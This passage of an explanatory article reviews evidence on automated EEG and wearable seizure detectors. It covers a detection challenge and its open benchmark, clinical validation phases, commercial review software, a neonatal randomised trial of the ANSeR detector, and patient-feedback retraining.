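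Dan and colleagues see signs of progress since Neureka, whose winner had a sensitivity of 12 per cent at 1.44 false alarms per day. SeizureTransformer's sensitivity was three times as high at a similar false-alarm rate. However, Neureka used different recordings and time-aligned scoring, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In the one-hour example, changing the scoring method alone raised sensitivity from 8 to 100 per cent.

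### The open benchmark

The organisers have turned the challenge into a permanent benchmark. According to EPFL's *SzCORE* repository, developers submit a program, automatic checks confirm that it runs, and the platform scores it without internet access and updates a public website. Hospitals can also use the platform to test programs on their own recordings.

If a hidden test set is permanent, teams can use it to choose their programs without ever seeing the data. Each submission returns a score, so a team can submit 50 versions and keep the best one. A single contest mostly avoids this problem. Limiting submissions or introducing new recordings from time to time would reduce it.

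Newer detectors have already outscored the challenge winner on other recordings. Sverrisson and Guðmundsson compared their LookAroundNet with SeizureTransformer, EventNet and other strong programs from the benchmark. LookAroundNet had higher F1 scores on every test set except SeizeIT1, where it did not lead in event-based scoring. They inspected its false alarms in a collection of long home recordings and found that some were real seizures the labellers had missed. Some of the false alarms in the Danish recordings may also be real seizures, although this is less likely because three experts labelled those recordings independently.

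The standard scores also ignore when an alarm sounds, so one in the last second of a four-minute seizure counts as much as one at the start. Mohammadi and Zarei therefore also measured delays, and tested how common recording problems affect four detectors. Some of these problems delayed detection by up to 62 seconds. Simulated noise from poor electrode contact lowered one detector's sensitivity from 57 to 6 per cent. Staff might not notice such a failure, because they would also hear no alarm if the patient were not having a seizure.

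### What the competitors trained on

None of the 20 methods in the challenge trained on the Bonn dataset. Fifteen used the Temple seizure corpus, six used CHB-MIT and six used Siena, with some using more than one. The challenge therefore provides evidence about the scores that developers in this field report, but it did not directly test classifiers trained on Bonn. Most of those developers had not reported near-perfect results.

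A Bonn classifier could not enter without major changes. Its developer would have to combine 19 channels, slide the classifier along the recording and merge its outputs, and could not test any of these steps on the Bonn files.

The 2025 report gives some indirect evidence about the effect of training data. The five methods that did not use Temple had F1 scores of 2 to 6 per cent, while the top five submissions were all trained on it. Several methods that used Temple also scored below 6 per cent, and the methods differed in design, so the comparison cannot isolate that effect. Still, if programs trained on many hours of scalp EEG from CHB-MIT did this badly on new patients in Denmark, 39 minutes of selected seizure segments from at most five people are unlikely to be enough training data.

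## 2018 to 2026: Seizure detectors in hospitals and homes

A hidden test set still measures only how well a program's output agrees with experts' labels. In a hospital or at home, someone also has to notice the alarm, judge whether it is real and respond in time. Some studies test these steps directly. Since 2018, researchers have had a common scale for grading the evidence.

### Phases of testing

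*Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices* (Beniczky and Ryvlin, 2018) divides studies into five phases, numbered 0 to 4, based on their patients, recordings, method of analysis and reference standard (the labels that count as correct). *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* says that a phase 0 study can use existing recordings as a proof of concept for a new algorithm. Phase 3 studies provide strong evidence of accuracy, and phase 4 studies follow devices in everyday use.

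*Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone*, a 2025 phase 3 study, lists eight requirements for that phase. The table compares a typical study that uses only the Bonn dataset with those requirements.

| Phase 3 requirement | Typical Bonn-only study |
|---|---|
| at least 20 patients with seizures | at most five |
| at least 30 recorded seizures | number unknown |
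| a dedicated device | none |
| continuous measurement | selected segments of 23.6 seconds |
| more than one centre | all patients from one hospital's archive |
| algorithm and threshold fixed in advance | often chosen by their scores on the same files |
| detection in real time | analysis of old recordings |
| video-EEG as the reference | the set that each file belongs to |

A Bonn-only study is therefore phase 0, even if its accuracy is 100 per cent. Wang and Yuan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management*, describe a program with 99.2 per cent accuracy on Bonn and 100 per cent on a dataset from New Delhi, and list it as unvalidated in real-world settings. The evidence for detectors that use other signals is often at an equally early stage. *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection* graded 21 studies of detectors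 based on heart rate and other involuntary changes in the body. Only one reached phase 2, and ten trained and tested their algorithm on the same dataset.

The minimum sample sizes for phase 3 are small. If a device detected all 30 of 30 independent seizures, the lower bound on its sensitivity would be 0.05^(1/30), or 90 per cent. If it worked for all 20 of 20 patients, the lower bound on the share of patients it works for would be 86 per cent, compared with 55 per cent if it worked for five out of five.

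Results from Cleveland Clinic show why developers should settle on a program before its final test. *Deep Learning Models for Automatic Seizure Detection in Epilepsy*, by Krishnan and Alexopoulos, describes a neural network trained on scalp EEG from 995 patients. The developers compared five versions on 30 other patients, picked the best one and tested it on 38 more. At a specificity of 97 per cent, its sensitivity was 87 per cent in the 30 patients used to choose it and 64 per cent in the 38 new ones. Some of this drop may be due to chance, since both groups were small.

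### What the guideline recommends

In 2021, two international societies of epilepsy and EEG specialists published *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Beniczky, Wiebe and colleagues), a guideline on wearable detectors for use outside hospital. The guideline excluded several hundred phase 0 and phase 1 studies because of their high risk of bias. Only four of the remaining 28 studies had reached phase 3 or 4.

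All three phase 3 studies concerned tonic-clonic seizures, in which the whole body stiffens and then jerks. The devices measured arm movement, muscle activity, or movement and heart rate together, and none used EEG. According to the guideline, their sensitivity was 90 to 96 per cent, with 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms per day.

The total of 880 seizures overstates the strength of this evidence, because 809 of them came from one study of 28 people. That study's device detected 96 per cent of tonic-clonic seizures in the median patient, but only 81 per cent when all patients' tonic-clonic seizures were pooled. Fourteen of the 28 patients had also taken part in an earlier phase 1 study. Beniczky and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a patient's seizures tend to resemble one another.

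The guideline recommends validated devices for tonic-clonic seizures, especially for people who sleep alone but have someone who could reach them within five minutes of an alarm. It calls this recommendation weak because the devices evidently detect the seizures but may not improve patients' health. For other types of seizure, it advises against using the devices available at the time.

An EEG device has since reached a phase 3 trial. *Seizure Detection Devices* (Baumgartner, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which tested a headband with one EEG channel in 102 patients with absence seizures. The headband detected 93 per cent of seizures in the median patient, but the average was 79 per cent because it worked much less well for some patients. It raised no false alarms in 65 per cent of patients, but the average across all patients was about 13 per day.

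### Software that helps specialists review recordings

Hospitals use commercial programs to mark possible seizures in long recordings. *Systematic comparison of Commercial seizure detection Software* (Koren, Colabrese and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on 6,826 hours of video-EEG from 80 patients with 912 seizures. Koren's group compared earlier versions and a third product in a 2021 study of 81 randomly selected patients. The table gives average results per patient, and the ranges for 2025 cover different sensitivity settings.

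| Software | Comparison | Seizures found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESA 2.0 | 2021 | 68% | 17 |
| Encevis 1.7 | 2021 | 78% | 5 |
| Persyst 13 | 2021 | 81% | 22 |
| Encevis 2.0 | 2025 | 81–89% | 12–22 |
| Persyst 14 | 2025 | 67–71% | 2–4 |

In 2021, the three products showed a statistically significant difference in false alarms but not in sensitivity. Each program found every seizure in some patients and none in others. Of the two remaining products, the updated Encevis found more seizures but raised more false alarms, while the updated Persyst found fewer seizures and raised fewer false alarms. A hospital that installed either update would have had to reassess how far to trust the software.

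The patients in the 2025 comparison had about 3.2 seizures per day of recording. If the averages applied to all the recordings together, between a third and a half of Persyst's marks would be real seizures, compared with 11 to 18 per cent of Encevis's. The Austrian Institute of Technology makes Encevis and lists the 2025 paper among its publications, so the comparison is probably not independent of the institute.

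The results for Persyst 14 are somewhat worse than those in the maker's own study, in which Scheuer and colleagues reported 78 per cent sensitivity and one false alarm per day. Different patients and labels could explain the gap, which is much smaller than the one between most developers' scores and their results in the 2025 challenge.

Regulators accept similar figures. *Wearable Reduced-Channel EEG System for Remote Seizure Monitoring* cites a sensitivity of 75 per cent and 7 false alarms per day from the US Food and Drug Administration's document on Encevis. It gives 81 per cent and 5 per day for Persyst 12, the product makers most often compare new software with. Makers can obtain US clearance by showing that a product performs about as well as one already on the market, so clearance does not mean that a sensitivity of 75 per cent is enough for every purpose.

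Software can save specialists time even when it raises many false alarms. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a study of 12 patients with absence seizures who wore two EEG channels behind the ear. The software found 92 per cent of the seizures but raised about 22 false alarms per day. When a specialist checked the events it marked, they found 83 per cent of the seizures, compared with 81 per cent when they read the entire recording. With either method, 89 per cent of the events they accepted were real. Checking the marks took 5 to 10 minutes for a day of EEG, instead of one to two hours.

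The harm from a missed seizure depends on how many others the program finds. If a patient has ten similar seizures during a hospital stay, finding seven may be enough for a diagnosis. But if the program finds none, as happened with some patients in 2021, the specialist may wrongly conclude that the patient had no seizures. Koren and colleagues consider the software ready for routine use, as long as trained staff know its weaknesses.

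*Artificial intelligence for automated detection of interictal epileptiform discharges*, a 2026 review, also supports expert checking. It cites a series of 267 long recordings in which Encevis was sensitive but not specific enough to be used alone. It recommends that studies measure the time specialists spend on review, how many marks they reject and which important events they miss.

### A randomised trial with newborns

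Software for newborns has undergone a more demanding test. In *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition*, Pavel, Rennie and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 264 babies who had seizures or were at high risk of them to care with or without a detector called ANSeR. The babies were in eight intensive care units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, and the researchers analysed the results for 258 of them.

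All the babies had continuous EEG monitoring. In one group, a program on a bedside laptop also displayed the probability of a seizure and sounded an alarm when it passed 0.5. Every hour, staff noted whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts later marked the recordings without knowing which group a baby belonged to, and a seizure counted if their marks overlapped by at least 30 seconds. The trial measured how well the staff recognised seizures, which depends on more than the program's accuracy.

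| Outcome | With ANSeR | Without ANSeR | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with seizures that staff recognised | 66.0% | 45.3% | +20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
| Babies with seizures whom staff identified | 81.3% | 89.5% | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff correctly identified | 84.4% | 89.1% | −4.8 (−14.1 to 4.6) |
| Babies with seizures who received a needless drug | 37.5% | 31.6% | +5.9 (−14.0 to 26.3) |
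| Babies without seizures who received a needless drug | 10.4% | 4.3% | +6.1 (−0.3 to 13.5) |

Staff recognised more of the hours in which seizures occurred, but the improvement was smaller than the 25 points the researchers had planned to detect. Staff did not get better at identifying which babies had seizures. One recognised seizure may be enough to start treatment, but doctors also need to know whether the seizures continue. More time in seizure goes with worse long-term outcomes for newborns.

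The interval for seizure hours is wide because Pavel and colleagues resampled whole babies instead of single hours to account for clustering. Treating all 659 seizure hours as independent would have given an interval of about 13 to 28 points, less than half the actual width.

Needless drugs are the main harm of a false alarm in this setting. In the trial, a dose counted as needless if the experts found no seizure in that hour or the one before. Among babies without seizures, 10 of 96 received a needless drug with ANSeR and 4 of 92 without it. This difference could be chance, but the interval also includes an increase of up to 13.5 percentage points. The evidence is therefore weaker than Pavel and colleagues' conclusion that ANSeR did not lead to unnecessary medication.

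The researchers chose the alarm threshold to keep false alarms rare. In earlier tests, the detector had found 53 per cent of seizures at a threshold of 0.5, with about one false alarm per day, and 75 per cent at a threshold of 0.3, with about nine. They feared that staff would lose confidence in an alarm that was often wrong and silence it. Staff might therefore have recognised fewer seizures with the more sensitive setting.

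An alarm also does not guarantee that staff recognise a seizure. Staff failed to identify six babies with seizures in the ANSeR group, although the program had raised alarms for four of them. Pavel and colleagues think staff probably missed those four because the seizures were short.

ANSeR seemed to help most at weekends, when fewer experts were likely to be available. Staff recognised 73 per cent of seizure hours at weekends with ANSeR and 37 per cent without it, compared with 63 and 47 per cent on weekdays. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, so another study would need to confirm it. Four years later, *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns* still described the trial as the only published multicentre randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns.

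### Alerts in intensive care

In adult intensive care, the most urgent task is recognising the prolonged seizures of status epilepticus. Baumgartner and colleagues report 100 per cent sensitivity and 93 per cent specificity for an automatic mobile EEG alert that measures how much of the recent recording consists of seizures.

These figures are good enough for an alert that prompts a specialist to look at the EEG, but not for one that triggers treatment by itself. Of the 604 headband recordings that Alsherbini and colleagues studied, between 4 and 18 showed status epilepticus, depending on which experts voted. An alert with the same sensitivity and specificity would find all of these cases but wrongly flag about 41 or 42 other recordings, so 9 to 30 per cent of its alerts would be right. A doctor who treated every alert as status epilepticus would give strong drugs to many patients who did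 not need them.

The absence of an alert could be more useful, because it would make status epilepticus unlikely. But if a sensitivity of 100 per cent came from only ten cases, its lower confidence bound would be 74 per cent.

A correct alert still needs someone to interpret it. Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026) explains that too few specialists are available to watch continuous EEG live. The clinic is working with the company Piramidal on software to interpret recordings as they arrive.

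### Alarms at home

Detectors often perform worse at home, where patients move around and nobody reattaches a loose electrode. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a program that used two EEG channels behind the ear to detect focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain. Among 16 hospital patients, it found 52 per cent of the seizures, with about 171 false alarms per day. Among 16 people at home, it found 23 per cent, with about 186 false alarms per day. Their review gives the precision at home as 0.04 without a unit. The F1 score of 0.001 implies that this is a percentage, which means that only about one alarm in 2,500 was real.

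No family could respond to 186 alarms a day. Even the 22 a day that take a specialist only a few minutes would be unbearable if each one woke a parent. People who stop responding or switch the device off lose its protection.

Missing a tonic-clonic seizure at home can be fatal. Beniczky and colleagues cite a study in which people who had at least one such seizure a year and did not share a bedroom had 67 times the usual risk of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Each year, about a quarter of people with tonic-clonic seizures suffer a serious injury from one. For these patients, some false alarms may be worth accepting. If a patient has one tonic-clonic seizure a month, 0.2 to 0.67 false alarms per day amounts to 6 to 20 false alarms for each seizure. The device in the largest phase 3 study, which monitored people at night, raised only about one false alarm a month.

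False alarms can also distort seizure counts. Beniczky and colleagues point out that movement sets off many wearable detectors, so a more active month could look like one with more seizures. A doctor who relied on that count might increase a drug dose unnecessarily. The guideline therefore did not recommend wearable devices for counting seizures.

Devices implanted under the skin avoid some of these problems, but they do not suit everyone. Baumgartner and colleagues describe a pilot study in which specialists could see every seizure in implant recordings from five patients during a hospital stay. The detection software found all the seizures in three patients, but only some or none in the other two.

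### Thirteen patients who corrected their detector

Patients can help reduce false alarms by telling the detector when it is wrong. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with 13 patients staying in an epilepsy monitoring unit for several days. Eleven had scalp electrodes and two had electrodes inside the skull. A smartphone app notified them of possible seizures and prompted them to mark whether each was real. The app also used a large language model to answer questions about their recordings.

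*Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time*, by the study's funder, the US National Institutes of Health (2026), reports that patients marked more than 67 per cent of the detections as true, false or uncertain. Retraining the detector on their answers reduced false alarms by about 80 per cent, and experts' feedback reduced them by another 2 per cent. *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy* reports that five of the 13 patients spontaneously asked to use the system after leaving hospital.

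Yesil (2026) reports in *AI App Helps Patients Retrain Epilepsy Seizure Detectors* that the improvement comes from a pseudoprospective simulation, in which the detector trains only on earlier recordings, as in time-series cross-validation. This is a fair way to estimate how a detector would improve over time, but it does not show whether patients would keep answering for months or whether they would be safer.

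Thirteen people are enough to show that the system can work and that some patients want it, but too few to estimate how often it would fail. By the same calculation as for the Bonn dataset, even if retraining had helped all 13, it might not help up to 21 per cent of similar patients. The funder calls this study a proof of concept, and the researchers plan larger studies outside hospital.

The benefit also depends on the initial false alarm rate. An 80 per cent reduction would cut 20 false alarms a day to 4, which is still too many for a home alarm, but it would cut one a day to one every five days.

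Patients also cannot reliably tell which detections are real. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a hospital study in which patients failed to document 56 per cent of their seizures, including 86 per cent of those that began during sleep. If a patient marks an unnoticed seizure as a false alarm, retraining could teach the detector to ignore similar ones. False alarms would then appear to fall while the detector missed more of the seizures that the patient most needed it to find. Larger studies therefore need experts to check the recordings, even if the detector learns only from patients' feedback.

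### Why imperfect detectors can still help

Relying on patients' own reports is often worse than using an imperfect detector. In the study of absence seizures, patients reported only 8 per cent of their seizures, while a specialist who checked the program's marks found 83 per cent. Even the program that found only 23 per cent of seizures at home detected 19 unreported seizures during sleep. A program with so many errors would be useless as an alarm, but a specialist could still learn something from the recordings.

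Doctors may not need a complete count to adjust treatment. Kerr and colleagues cite simulations in which errors in seizure counts made little difference to the long-term choice and dose of drugs, as long as at least 10 per cent of seizures were counted. This is plausible if a detector misses a steady share of seizures. Suppose it finds 30 per cent of a patient's seizures and a new drug reduces them from 20 to 10 a month. The count falls from 6 to 3, and the doctor can still see that it has halved. But with 40 false alarms a month, the total would fall only from 46 to 43, and the improvement would be easy to miss unless someone checked the detections.

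The accuracy a detector needs therefore depends on its use. *Minimum clinical utility standards for wearable seizure detectors*, by Goldenholz, Karoly and colleagues, notes that no clear guidelines set a minimum accuracy, and uses simulated patients to estimate one for each use.

There is also some evidence of a direct benefit for tonic-clonic seizures. Beniczky and colleagues cite a survey of 71 users of a wrist-worn device, which suggests that the device helped to prevent injuries. The median user had one false alarm every ten days, and 10 per cent of users stopped wearing it. The survey was retrospective, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The American Academy of Neurology's *Study: Smartwatch app detects seizures with low rate of false alarms* (2026) reported that an app accurately detected tonic-clonic seizures. When the guideline appeared, it was uncertain whether such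 alarms bring help quickly enough to prevent sudden deaths, and Baumgartner and colleagues still found no evidence of this in 2025.
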